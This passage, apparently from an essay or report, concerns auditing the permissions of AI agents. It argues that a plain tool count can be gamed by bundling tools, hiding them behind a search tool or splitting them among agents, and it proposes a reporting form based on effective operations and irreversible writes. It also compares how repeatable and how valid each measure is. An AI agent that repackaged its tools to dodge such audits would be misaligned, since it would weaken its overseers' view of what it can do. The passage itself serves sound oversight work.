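| Hides 50 of them behind a search tool | 11 shown at the start | The same 60 operations | 2: 61 tools registered |
| Divides them among three agents that exchange messages | 20 each | 20 operations each, 60 between them | 5: lists the other agents |
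| Removes 40 tools | 20 | 20 operations | 4 and 7: 40 operations fewer |

The policy's author intended only the last of these. The first is the bundling that GitHub did for ordinary reasons, and a developer could do it here without being dishonest. A reviewer who sees only the tool count would credit the developer who merged the tools with a 75% reduction. Line 4 shows that the agent can still do everything it could before, and line 7 confirms this by listing 60 tools removed, 15 added and no operations removed.

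The limit also puts some careful developers at a disadvantage. A developer who follows OWASP's advice and replaces a shell with 25 narrow tools breaks the policy, but would have complied by keeping the shell.

A limit on effective writes would be harder to evade than a limit on tools, because repackaging the tools doesn't change the number of effective writes. But a company that runs its own service can merge operations in the API as easily as it can merge tools in a list. A limit on irreversible operations depends on someone's judgement of what is irreversible, and a developer near the limit might argue that moving mail to the trash is reversible even though the trash empties after 30 days. It seems better to use any such limit to decide which agents get a closer look than to approve every agent below it.

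### The case for the plain count

Someone who prefers the plain count can object that the form gives up the count's main advantage, which is that everyone who counts the same list gets the same number. On this view, that consistency matters more than the form's added refinement. Auditors who have to decide which tools are general-purpose or which writes nobody can undo will disagree, as the experts who labelled servers in Stein's study did. A developer under pressure can also dispute a label more easily than the length of a list.

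This is a good argument for repeatability, which means that different people get the same result. Validity is a separate property, which means that the result measures what it is supposed to. A tool count is more valid than an arbitrary measure, but it can be exactly repeatable and still rank agents backwards, as it does with agents A, B and C.

The form doesn't require giving up one for the other, because most of its content is as mechanical as the plain count.

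| Line | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit and date | Dates and versions | The choice of unit, made once for all reports |
| 2. Tools | The length of the list, and whether a harmless test call succeeds | Whether it is safe to test a tool that writes |
| 3. General-purpose tools | Input schemas, network rules, installed programs | Whether a free-form input really makes a tool general-purpose |
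| 4. Effective operations | Which operations the tools and scopes allow, and the method of each request | Which of the writes nobody can undo |
| 5. Resources | The projects and databases that the credential can list | Which of them are sensitive |
| 6. Credentials | Scopes, expiry dates, who can read the file | Who ought to be responsible |
| 7. Changes | The differences between two lists | Whether a difference matters |

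The protocol has made the mechanical part easier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that a server's tool list no longer varies between connections, so an auditor who reconnects with the same credential shouldn't get a different list just because the connection is new. Under the earlier revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), servers that support change notifications should send one to clients when the list changes. A log of these notifications could prompt someone to update line 7, but comparing the lists is safer because not every server sends them.

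The Index's annotators and reviewers disagreed on only 37 of 1,350 fields, or under 3%, which is somewhat encouraging for the parts that people fill in. But the reviewers were checking existing entries, which tends to produce more agreement than starting from blank ones, so consistent reporting is probably harder than this rate suggests. Many of the fields also cover facts, such as a release date or a price, which are probably easier to agree on. That is still a reason to ask auditors for facts wherever possible and to keep the labels few.

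The auditor should give a name and a reason for each remaining judgement, and keep these judgements out of the mechanical totals. Suppose two auditors of C disagree about whether deleting a server is irreversible when the provider keeps a copy for a week. They can report "14 or 15 writes that nobody can undo". They still agree that C has 304 effective operations and 122 writes, so they disagree about only one operation.

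The plain count of tools is enough if every tool is narrow, the credentials and packaging haven't changed, and the reader only wants to know whether the list has grown. A company with 500 agents could have a program fill in the mechanical parts of the form for all of them every night. People would then need to complete the form only for agents with a possible general-purpose tool or at least one effective write, and could leave an agent like A, with its 40 read-only tools, for later.
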